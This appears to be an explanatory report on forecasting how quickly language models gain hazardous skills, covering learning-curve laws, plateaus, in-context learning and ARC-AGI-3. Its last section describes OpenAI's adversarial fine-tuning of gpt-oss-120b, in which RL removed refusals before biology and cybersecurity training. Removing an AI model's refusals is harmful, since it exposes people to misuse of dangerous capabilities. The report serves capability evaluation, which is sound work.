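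A model probably already knows some parts of most hazardous skills but not others. Suppose that the model in the teaching case already knew 900 of the 1,000 facts but did not show it. One example might bring out all 900, so the model would cross a threshold of 70% of the facts almost immediately. To reach a threshold of 95%, it would have to learn half of the remaining 100 facts, which would take about 700 more examples chosen at random. Average loss can also barely change when a model learns a rare skill. If 1% of test questions call for a hazardous skill and learning it lowers the loss by 3 bits on each, the average loss falls by only 0.03 bits.

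Loss can also improve when the skill does not. Isik and colleagues found this with translation, and the same happened with reasoning in the smaller models studied in *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*.

A slow start is weaker evidence than a fast one, because poor training can also cause it. If the step size is too small, even a model that has the skill will improve slowly. EDL also depends on the training settings, so Donoway and colleagues advise keeping them fixed when comparing models. They developed the measure for supervised fine-tuning, and it would need further work before anyone could use it for RL. Some safeguards also hide a skill from most elicitation methods, as Hofstätter and colleagues found with code. Before concluding that a skill is absent, an evaluator should therefore try several training settings and more than one elicitation method, and preferably compare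 the model with one known to lack the skill.

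## Plateaus, ceilings and sudden jumps

All the laws so far describe a learner who improves along one continuous curve, but some learners seem to stop improving for a while and then start again. In 1897 the psychologists William Bryan and Noble Harter published learning curves for telegraph operators receiving Morse code. The curves appeared to contain plateaus, periods when practice brought little or no gain. The usual explanation is that operators first transcribed one letter at a time until they could go no faster, then learned to listen for larger patterns.

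*Plateaus and Asymptotes*, a review of this history, reports that psychologists of the period argued over whether plateaus were real. The doubt was reasonable. Watson (2002), of Indiana University, wrote on a mailing list for hearing researchers that the plateaus seem, statistically, to be "more in the eye of the beholder". He was more impressed that the operators trained five or six days a week for months without reaching any clear ceiling.

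### Breaks in individual curves

A few noisy learning curves are not enough to show whether plateaus exist, because chance alone will produce some flat stretches. In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) used 25,280 curves from the brain-training website Lumosity, each with 500 scores from one person on one of four tasks, such as deciding whether a symbol matched the one before it. They fitted each curve with a single power law and with a series of power laws, which could switch from one to the next at any point as long as each covered at least 50 scores. When comparing the two fits, they penalized extra constants so that the series would not be favored just for being more flexible.

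The average curve for each task was smooth, and a single power law explained more than 99% of its variation. But one smooth curve best described only 14% to 22% of people on each task, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection*. Most of the others had curves with two or three pieces. Donner and Hardy's method wrongly found a break in 18% of simulated curves that had none, which is too low a rate to explain the breaks in about four out of five people.

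Allowing breaks between pieces improved the fit much more than changing the shape of each piece. After Donner and Hardy subtracted the estimated measurement noise, a single power law explained 86.0% of the variation in individual scores, and a chain of power laws explained 90.7%. Chains of simpler power laws and chains of exponentials, with the same number of constants, came within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The long dispute between power laws and exponentials therefore matters little to a forecaster whose learner is about to start a new piece.

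Scores dropped immediately at 78% of the breaks, but within 50 exercises they were above the old curve's projection in more than 80% of cases. Later pieces of the curve also tended to have higher ceilings. Donner and Hardy think people were changing strategy, though they had no record of what anyone was doing. Forgetting after time away could explain the drops but not the higher scores that followed.

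### Changes of method

Experiments on mental arithmetic recorded which strategy people used on each attempt. People saw problems such as 45 × 27 many times, and before each attempt they had less than a second to choose whether to recall the answer or calculate it. Psychologists fitted one power law to all of a person's response times, and separate ones to the times for recalled and calculated answers. The separate curves fitted better in all 46 comparisons. People went back and forth between the two strategies two or three times on a typical problem, but when the times were averaged over everyone, a single curve appeared to fit almost perfectly and the switching was invisible.

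*Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* (Wayne Gray and John Lindstedt, 2017) proposes looking for such changes in the irregular parts of individual curves. A dip may mean that someone is trying a new method, and a leap may mean that the method has worked. One of the paper's examples is Space Fortress, a complex video game that nine people played for 31 hours each. Destefano and Gray report that the smooth average curve did not match any player's progress.

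*The Essence of Interaction in Boundedly Complex, Dynamic Task Environments*, by Gray, Lindstedt and colleagues, describes a game player who discovered that destroying the fortress fast enough kept mines from ever appearing. This also lost the points for destroying mines, so the player's total fell and the player dropped the idea. Some 70 games later, the same player found a way to use the mines against the fortress that even the researchers who had programmed the game didn't know was possible. The scores swung wildly during this second experiment too, so a dip shows at most that something has changed, and the change may be a failure.

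People may stay on a plateau because a better method can be worse at first. Suppose someone scores 60 with a familiar method whose ceiling is 62. A new method starts at 40 and has a ceiling of 90, and each trial closes about 2% of the remaining gap to that ceiling. The new method passes 62 after 29 trials, but anyone who gives up after ten will have reached only 49 and will conclude that the old method is better. Gray and colleagues give the example of two-finger typists, many of whom go back to typing that way because touch typing is slower at first.

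Gray and colleagues distinguish a plateau, which a new method can overcome, from an asymptote, which is a limit built into the learner. They give the example of the high jump in the 1960s, when records were rising by millimetres and seemed close to a human limit until Dick Fosbury went over the bar backwards in 1968. Earlier jumpers had reached only the limit of their technique. A learning curve can likewise level off well below what the same learner could reach with another method.

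A simple machine learner showed the same dependence on method. Gray and colleagues describe two versions of a program that learned to play Tetris through reinforcement learning (RL), differing only in what they were rewarded for. The version rewarded for clearing lines quickly levelled off at around 100,000 points. The version rewarded for scoring points reached about 200,000, with dips and jumps along the way. Clearing four lines at once scores 7.5 times as much as clearing them singly, but it requires a dangerously high stack. The first version plateaued because its reward gave nothing extra for taking that risk.

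### The sigmoid law for reinforcement learning

Language models also level off under RL. The formula that researchers now commonly fit has an explicit ceiling:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the model's score after C units of compute, usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one specialised chip. R₀ is the score before training. A is the ceiling, so A − R₀ is the most that this kind of training can add. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of that gain, as putting C = C_mid into the formula confirms. B sets how steeply the score rises around the midpoint. (C stood for the ceiling in the earlier formula for test scores, and A and B had other meanings in the human laws.)

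With R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, C_mid = 10,000 and B = 1, the model scores 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000. With B = 2, it reaches 56% after 30,000 GPU-hours but scores lower early on, with 28% instead of 33% after 5,000.

Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the curve is an S. The share of the possible gain that remains is

1 / (1 + (C/C_mid)^B),

which has the same form as the rectified scaling law that Lin and colleagues fitted to loss after supervised fine-tuning, with C_mid^B in place of their D_l. As with that law, the slow start exists only on the logarithmic axis if B is 1 or less. If B is above 1, the model really does gain less from its first GPU-hours than from later ones.

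Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, introduced the law for this purpose and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test it. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems and held out 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times. They preferred the sigmoid to a power law because its fits were more stable, and they left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, before the score settled into a predictable path.

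In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the extrapolation closely matched the scores up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed close to the scores up to 45,000. These are among the best forecasts in the subject. However, the researchers had selected these training recipes for stability, and some of the alternatives became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the forecasts apply to improvement at the skill that training rewarded.

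The same experiments show how easily a ceiling can move. During RL, one program generates the model's attempts and another adjusts the weights, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Small errors matter because the training method relies on the ratio between those probabilities. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise numbers for the final layer's calculations in both programs, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same model, problems and reward. An evaluator who had seen only the first version level off would have had no sign that rounding errors were limiting it.

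The choice of loss formula and the batch size raised the ceiling. Changing the order of the problems, the way the software averaged losses or the way it rescaled rewards mostly affected how fast the model reached the ceiling. Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones, so a short comparison can pick the method with the lower ceiling.

### Two laws that fit equally well

Other researchers fit a simpler law with no ceiling, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points:

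R = R₀ + B_lin × ln(C/C_ref).

Here B_lin is the slope, and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two laws by training Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights, in two runs. One used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, then continued to step 350, by which time the runs had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200.

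The two laws were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. The table below uses the constants that Cheng and colleagues fitted to the mathematics-and-coding run's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. The data they fitted ended at around 4,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid law | Log-linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | 32% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 38% |
| 4,000 | 44% | 45% |
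| 8,000 | 46% | 52% |
| 40,000 | 47% | 67% |

The log-linear and sigmoid laws each explain about 98% of the variation in the observed scores. The log-linear law predicts that the model will reach a threshold of 60% at about 19,000 GPU-hours, while the sigmoid law predicts that it will never reach it.

Neither law fit both models in the longer runs. The model trained only on mathematics kept improving, close to the log-linear prediction. The model trained on mathematics and coding levelled off as the sigmoid predicted, both in its average score and on most of the individual tests. It was already the stronger model at step 200, scoring 46% on AIME 2024 against 33% for the mathematics-only model.

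Mathematics scores followed the fitted curves consistently in both runs. Coding and planning scores were less predictable, and most individual tests were noisier than the five-test average. This is a problem for forecasting hazardous skills, because evaluators will often want to know how a skill develops when training targets something else.

The fitted ceilings were unreliable even where the curve matched the data. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the ceiling for the mathematics-and-coding run was 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured training in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in steps, although the scores were the same. For the mathematics-only run, the fitted ceiling was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed, with a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours. The model scored 35% at step 200. Such a fit gives almost no information about where the curve will level off, and Cheng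 and colleagues warn against reading the fitted ceilings as long-run limits.

### Learning as a shift among strategies

Cheng and colleagues also measured how mathematics training changed the range of strategies the Qwen model used. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from six tests, both before and after training, and had another AI model group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, eight of the original answers sorted the numbers and ran a binary search, six compared every pair and two did something else. After training, all 16 used the binary search.

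After training, 12.7% of answers used a strategy that was missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Training may have produced new strategies, but 16 answers are too few to show that the original model never used them. A strategy it used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

In Cheng and colleagues' theory, a model answers a problem by picking a strategy and then carrying it out. RL raises the probability of strategies that have succeeded on the training problems, and the change spreads to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. The model improves on those problems if they need the same strategies, and gets worse if they need strategies that training has made less likely. Cheng and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, both the sigmoid and the log-linear law approximate this process over a limited stretch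 of training. A close fit to either law is therefore no reason to trust it far outside that stretch.

As in the human account, much of the gain comes from using a better method more often, but the differences matter for forecasting. When a person switches method, their learning curve shows a visible break, usually with a dip. A model can go from using a strategy in half of its attempts to using it in nearly all of them without any break, and a test score averages such shifts over many questions. The human curves also include steady improvement within each strategy. The theory's scaling results assume that the model has finished improving at carrying out strategies, so the theory is not evidence that RL improves only the selection of strategies.

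A narrower set of strategies can make a model worse at some problems even as its average rises. On one programming-contest problem, the Qwen model gave 375 correct answers in 1,024 attempts before training. After training on mathematics and coding, it gave none, because every program it wrote was too slow. On AIME 2024, mathematics training raised the success rate per attempt from 16% to 33%, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%. The drop was two problems out of 30, one of which the original model had solved once and the other three times, so it could easily be chance.

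The opposite happened on BoxNet, a planning test that the original model nearly always failed. Mathematics training raised that model's success rate per attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once from 34% to 51%. Gemma-3-12B-IT, the second model in the experiments, failed all 1,024 attempts at one BoxNet problem before training and succeeded 749 times afterward.

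### Long waits and sudden gains

The theory can also produce a plateau followed by a jump. Take its simplest case, with one training problem, and let p be the model's chance of choosing a strategy that works. RL then changes p at a rate proportional to

p²(1 − p)².

One factor of p(1 − p) measures how strongly the reward pushes the model towards working strategies. This push is weak when almost all attempts fail or almost all succeed. The other factor is there because a given push barely changes the probability of success when that probability is near 0 or 1.

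Integrating this rate gives the time that each part of the climb takes, in arbitrary units:

| Change in p | Time |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 10% | 1,000 |
| 1% to 10% | 95 |
| 10% to 90% | 27 |
| 90% to 99% | 95 |

A model that starts with a 0.1% success rate stays on the initial plateau about ten times as long as one that starts at 1%, but both then climb from 10% to 90% equally fast. During nearly all of that plateau, an ordinary test of 50 attempts would probably show at most one or two successes, so an evaluator could easily mistake the plateau for a ceiling.

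GRPO, the RL method that Cheng and colleagues used, gives extra weight to successes on problems the model rarely solves, which should shorten these times. But the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. At a success rate of p = 0.1%, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only 1.6% of the time.

Sun, Cao and colleagues reported a case of this kind in *DELTA-Code* (2025), which tests whether RL can teach models to solve programming problems that they could not solve before. After a long plateau with almost no reward, some models climbed abruptly to near-perfect accuracy. The researchers had to help them through the plateau, for instance by first giving partial credit for programs that passed some of the tests. The plateau's length therefore depended partly on the reward, as it did in Tetris.

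Supervised training can produce delayed jumps for another reason. In 2022 Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks from scratch on arithmetic with remainders, giving them part of the table of answers and testing them on the rest. In one run the network memorised its training examples within about 1,000 steps, but showed little sign of solving new ones until about 100,000 and needed close to a million to solve nearly all of them. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

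Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a network whose score on new examples jumped suddenly as it learned modular addition. They found that a general method had been forming gradually while the score was still flat, and that the score rose once the network dropped its memorised answers. A measurement inside the network could therefore have given warning of the jump. But the researchers designed theirs after working out the method the network used, and an evaluator would rarely know what to look for in a hazardous skill.

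Grokking is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. The classic demonstrations trained tiny networks from scratch, with thousands of passes through a small dataset. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has many general methods, and most runs make only a few passes. It most resembles the demonstrations when a trainer has very few good examples and repeats them many times. Even then, a pretrained model may find a general solution early, or memorise the examples and never improve.

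These cases show that sudden gains are possible, but not how often they occur in fine-tuning generally, because the tasks were artificial or unusually difficult. Average scores in the runs by Khatri and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues rose smoothly enough to fit simple curves. A smooth average can still hide large changes on single problems, like Gemma's rise from 0 to 749 successes, although scores from before and after training cannot show whether such a change was sudden. A pass mark on a long task can also make steady growth in the underlying skill look like a jump. An evaluator should probably expect smooth curves for broad tests and be much less confident about any one narrow skill.

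Repeated sampling takes little compute and can give some warning of a jump. If a model succeeds in three of 1,000 attempts at a problem, it already has a strategy that RL can reinforce, so a flat curve may rise later. Even if the model fails in all of 1,024 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.29%, as Cheng and colleagues point out.

### What a plateau can bound

A plateau reached with one training method limits the model only if nobody has a better method. Besides the RL runs, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 40,000 worked mathematics solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. This version scored 63% on AIME 2024, well above the ceilings of 36% and 47% that the sigmoid fits had given for the two RL runs.

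Treating 47% as the model's limit would have underestimated it by at least 16 percentage points, even though both methods were already in common use. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the worked solutions contained knowledge from a stronger model, which wasn't available in the RL runs, but a determined trainer could also use those solutions. The same fine-tuning cut the model's coding score from 29% to 19%, so the method with the highest ceiling for one skill can be a poor choice for another.

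A moderate rise in a model's ceiling can change a forecast from never reaching a threshold to crossing it. The invented model had a ceiling of 65%, so it never reached its threshold of 70%. If a better method raised that ceiling by nine points, as much as the precision fix did, and the model still closed a tenth of the remaining gap to its ceiling with every thousand examples, it would cross the threshold after about 20,300 examples. An evaluator relying on the first method would have had reason to set no limit on further training.

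Learners have limits, so a plateau can be evidence of one even though a better method might always exist. The evidence is stronger when the evaluator has tried methods that could plausibly have broken the plateau. If RL, fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers and better supporting software all level off near the same score, a shared limit in the model becomes a reasonable explanation. Three RL runs that differ only in the order of the problems are much weaker evidence, since Khatri and colleagues found that such changes mostly affect the speed of learning.

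How reassuring a plateau is also depends on its likely cause. If the model lacks facts, as the models trained on filtered text did, changing the RL method is unlikely to help, because RL can reinforce only what the model sometimes produces. The trainer would need new data, and the difficulty of getting it gives some protection. If the model occasionally succeeds, the plateau is far less reassuring, because the model already has the skill and the remaining obstacle may be as easy to fix as a problem with the reward or a rounding error.

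If a model's weights are public, people can also fine-tune it with methods invented later. Khatri and colleagues' best recipe combined techniques that other groups had already published, and it reached a higher ceiling than the established recipes they compared it with. An evaluator can't test future recipes, but could fine-tune an older model with the methods of its own time and with today's. The difference between the two ceilings would give a rough estimate of how much future methods might raise the ceiling of a current model.

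## Learning from examples in the prompt

Unlike fine-tuning and RL, in-context learning does not change a model's weights. The user therefore has to supply the examples again in every session, but anyone who can send the model a long prompt can use this method.

Learning from examples in the prompt also costs almost nothing. By the usual approximation, processing a token in a prompt takes two operations per weight, a third of what training on it takes. For the model in the fine-tuning run described earlier, processing a prompt with 32 of the same examples takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, roughly 1/280 of the total for the whole run. Lack of money therefore won't stop a misuser, but the low cost also lets an evaluator measure this kind of learning directly instead of forecasting it.

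### Choosing among tasks the model knows

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a learning curve from the idea that examples help a model identify which task the user wants, out of those it has already learned. The model starts with a probability for each task. Each example raises the probability of the tasks that make that example likely, according to Bayes' theorem.

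Suppose that a prompt lists English words with their Spanish translations, and that the model gives only two tasks any chance: translating into Spanish and translating into Portuguese. It starts with a probability w of 1% for Spanish. The languages share many words, so say that a typical translation in the list has a probability p of 0.8 if the task is Spanish and q of 0.2 if it is Portuguese. Each example multiplies the odds of Spanish by p/q, which is 4 here, so after n examples the odds are

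w/(1 − w) × (p/q)ⁿ.

The odds grow exponentially because every example multiplies them by the same factor. The chance that the model gets the next word right is p times the probability of Spanish plus q times the probability of Portuguese.

| Examples | Odds of Spanish | Next word correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 44% |
| 4 | 2.6 | 63% |
| 5 | 10 | 75% |
| 8 | 660 | 80% |

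Let τ be the starting odds against the right task, (1 − w)/w, and let r be ln(p/q). The gap between the model's score and its ceiling of 80% is then

(p − q) × τ/(τ + exp(rn)),

which is the delayed exponential law that Evans and colleagues fitted to human practice. Here the delay has a definite cause, the low probability that the model first gave to the right task. Improvement is fastest after (ln τ)/r examples, or 3.3 in this case. Real examples vary in how informative they are, so the odds grow unevenly, but their logarithm still rises by a constant amount on average.

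A low starting probability causes little delay. If the model had given Spanish one chance in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the fastest improvement would have come after 6.6 examples. How easily the examples distinguish the tasks matters much more. With q at 0.76 instead of 0.2, and w back at 1%, the fastest improvement would have come after about 90 examples. So if a model knows a hazardous skill but rarely shows it, a few clear examples might elicit it.

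If the starting probability is zero, no number of examples will raise it. On this account, examples in a prompt can only elicit a skill the model already has. Documents in the prompt can still supply missing facts, as they did for the models trained on filtered text.

### When a power law appears

The exponential result depends on the model choosing from a short list. Suppose the examples are sentences by an unknown writer, and the model has to estimate how often she ends one with a question mark. If the only possible rates are 20% and 80%, a few sentences are enough to identify the right one, but if the rate could be anything, the model will always struggle to distinguish the true rate from others very close to it. By standard statistical theory, the typical error in the estimate then shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, and the excess loss shrinks as about 1/(2n). This is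 a power law, in which doubling the number of examples halves the excess loss.

Averaging across tasks can also produce a power law. The tasks in a benchmark differ in how informative their examples are, so r varies from task to task. The earlier derivation for a group of people who learn at different speeds then applies to the benchmark's average score, at least where the delays are short.

Arora and colleagues compared their law with three others on small models they trained from scratch on strings of symbols. The strings came from five artificial generators, each treated as one task. The table gives each law's typical error as a share of the average probability it was meant to predict, first with the law fitted to the whole curve, then with it fitted to only the first 5% of the points and used to predict the rest.

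| Law | Error on the whole curve | Error when extrapolating |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 2.8% | 4.9% |
| Power | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Logistic | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Bounded power | 2.7% | 11.4% |

The bounded power law is the human power law with a term for prior practice, and the logistic law has the same form as the sigmoid law for RL. All four laws fit the whole curve about equally well, but the worst law's extrapolation error is more than twice the best law's. The Bayesian law's fitted starting probabilities also reflected the models' training, since they were roughly equal for the five generators, which had supplied equal shares of the training text.

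The advantage is much less clear on real models. Across seven models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion weights, every law fit the curves with an average error between 16.0% and 16.8%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners, since laws with no Bayesian basis fit equally well.

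### When more examples stop helping

Extra examples often make a model perform worse, but none of these laws allows for that when fitted to a model that is improving. Arora and colleagues had to leave out the last tenth of each model's context window (the longest prompt it accepts) because many models got worse near the end.

Some tests show a plateau. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic, so a model has to infer the new rule from examples. With no examples, models score about 20%, because ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to that share of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano improved steadily up to about 32 examples and then levelled off, although the test went up to 512. Two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights showed no clear improvement. On the algebra problems in *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning*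 (2025), Gemini models levelled off at about 10 examples and usually got worse beyond 50.

The best number of examples varies a great deal. *AdapShot* (2026) tried up to 1,024. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights peaked at 78% on one language test with 256 examples and then gradually declined, while a Llama model with 3 billion weights reached only 23% on a trivia test even with all 1,024. *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (2025) found that more examples made Claude 3.5 Haiku worse and had no clear effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also found that models did worse on a DNA-translation task with four long examples than with 64 short ones of the same total length, a difference that counting practice in tokens would have missed.

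The reversals seem to occur mainly because models have difficulty using long prompts. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86.3% on a mathematics test with eight examples and 82.3% with 400. Longer prompts led to more formatting mistakes, and a short summary distilled from the examples worked better than the full set. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), accuracy dropped sharply beyond 900 examples, but a model with 14 billion weights lost less accuracy than one with 7 billion.

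The results in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) are harder to explain that way. The paper used artificial languages to test two models that accept prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The loss on new examples fell until it matched the loss on examples already in the prompt, which left little to learn from further examples. Both losses rose only later, as the prompt neared the token limit. So there may be a real ceiling on what these models can learn from a prompt, with a separate decline after it.

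Models also struggle to learn from long reference documents. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn from supplied material and apply it. Every model did worse as the material got longer. GPT-5.1 did best, but it solved only 16.2% of the tasks with more than 32,000 tokens of material. More reasoning before answering made little difference with short documents but often helped with long ones. That is some reason to think newer models will do better, and most of the models in all these tests were either small or about a year old by late 2026.

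Examples in a prompt improve a model's performance quickly, but the gains level off earlier than with fine-tuning. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* found that three examples in a prompt worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000, but with more data fine-tuning kept improving while in-context learning got worse. An evaluator who uses in-context learning to bound a model's skill should try several numbers of examples and keep the best score, and should not assume from a plateau that fine-tuning would add nothing.

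### Learning an unfamiliar game

Most tests of in-context learning give the model its examples, but in the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 the model has to gather its own. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games, each played in turns on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games use no words or numbers, and the designers tried to make them unlike any existing game. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so it can learn about a game only through its prompt.

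The score measures how quickly the player learns, counted in actions. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

(h/a)²,

with h/a capped at 1.15. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Levels it fails to complete count as zero, and later levels count for more, so that the last of five is worth a third of the game. The figure for h comes from roughly the median player among those who completed the level on first seeing the game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them could finish.

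In March 2026 every frontier model scored below 1%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.5%. The scores were low mostly because the models failed to complete levels, not because they completed them slowly. The foundation stops a run at five times the human number of actions, so any completed level earns at least about 4%. An average of 0.5% therefore means that the model completed at most about an eighth of the levels by weight.

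OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did no better, scoring 0.43% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

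All of these scores come from a standard setup used for every developer's models. With software that is adapted to OpenAI's models and keeps their reasoning from one turn to the next, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same kind of change had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The Decoder notes that the official software had been discarding that model's reasoning after each action.

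Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol software that had it write each game's rules as a program and check the program against what happened. This raised its score on the 25 public games from 13% to 95% with the same weights. The public games are easier than the others, and anyone can study them while designing such software. Gains on them may not carry over to other games. In the foundation's own trials, one specialised setup raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Still, how fast a model learns depends on its software, and an evaluator who tests with poor software will underestimate that rate.

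### Faster than people, by one measure

With the adapted software, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games. It describes the pattern as "binary-like", meaning that once a frontier model has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. This resembles the Spanish case, where the score stays low and then climbs within a few examples, although nobody has fitted the Bayesian law to these games.

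Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason at any length between moves without adding to its count. The comparison looks different in dollars. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set, while human players were paid about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that matching people's efficiency does not establish that a model learned the same abstractions, so a model could match people on these games and still do worse when applying a skill to something new.

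It is also unclear whether newer models learn faster or just start with more relevant practice. The foundation believes that frontier models had trained on so many puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks that they had less need to adapt. Developers could also have trained models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, because the public ones have been available since March. The foundation made the private games different to guard against this, but relevant practice could still explain part of the rise. If it explains most of the rise, then the rise is weak evidence of how fast the same models would pick up a hazardous skill.

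Even so, the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% on the standard setup between July and September is too large for a forecaster to ignore. The invented model with a ceiling of 90% crosses its threshold after about 8,700 examples. If its successor has the same starting score and ceiling but closes a fifth of the remaining gap per thousand examples instead of a tenth, it crosses after about 4,100, and a margin based on the older model's rate would be too small. ARC-AGI-3 does not test fine-tuning, and a model that learns faster on it may not learn faster from fine-tuning. But Hernandez and colleagues found that the head start in fine-tuning grows with model size, so there is no good reason to assume that the fine-tuning rate stays fixed, and an evaluator has to measure it again on each new model.

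## Measured gains from fine-tuning in biology and cybersecurity

Few groups have trained a model in a hazardous domain and published how much it improved. OpenAI has published the fullest account for a large language model. Before the company released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. OpenAI published the copies' scores but kept the copies private.

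The attacker they imagined has technical expertise, good software for RL, the ability to collect specialist data, and a compute budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. The budget is an assumption about the attacker, not a measured cost of the training. The training was mostly RL, which rewarded the model first for complying with unsafe requests and then for skill in one of the two domains.

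Four internal tests served as proxies in biology. One has multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, and one requires long answers about biological threats. In the other two, the model must find the error in a laboratory protocol, which is published in ProtocolQA and unpublished in TroubleshootingBench. The table gives the percentage scores that Wallace and colleagues report at each stage. The expert figures also draw on OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

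| Version | Tacit knowledge | Long answers | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Web browsing added | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Biology training added | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| OpenAI o3, with browsing and no refusals | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Expert baseline | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

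OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for stronger safeguards, and the fine-tuned model did no better than o3 overall. (On tacit knowledge, the paper's text puts the fine-tuned model one point ahead of o3 and its chart puts it about one point behind, which amounts to a tie.)

### Refusals, browsing and skill

The long-answer test shows the largest gain, from zero to 71.5%, but it is the least informative about learning. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. Removing the refusals accounts for 62.5 of the 71.5 points, so most of the gain came from eliciting ability the model already had. On the other three tests, where the released model rarely refused, removing refusals changed the score by between −4 and +0.7 points.

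Browsing added 8.4 points on tacit knowledge and 0.9 to 4.4 on the others. Part of that gain may come from the model looking up what it doesn't know, which is closer to being given documents in a prompt than to being taught. The additional biology training, the stage most clearly aimed at skill, added 0.3 to 4.6 points, about two on average.

Wallace and colleagues also plot the long-answer score against training steps, one of the few published learning curves for a hazardous skill. But the curve starts near zero because of refusals, so it mostly shows how fast the refusals disappear. Fitting a learning law to it would therefore give a misleading estimate of how fast the model learns the skill.

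Protocol debugging was the skill furthest from expert level, and the researchers built training material specifically for it. Despite this, the fine-tuned model scored only 1.7 points higher than the released model on ProtocolQA, a difference of about two of the 108 questions. It scored nearly 14 points below the median expert, who scored 42%. The baseline in the table is stricter, at 54%.

ProtocolQA carried so much weight because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, according to METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI. METR made 17 recommendations, all of which had to be feasible within 14 business days, and OpenAI counted nine as adopted. One recommendation that METR considered urgent was to publish clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally for biology, but did not share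 them. Outsiders can therefore see how much fine-tuning changed the model's scores, but not how close it brought the model to the threshold.

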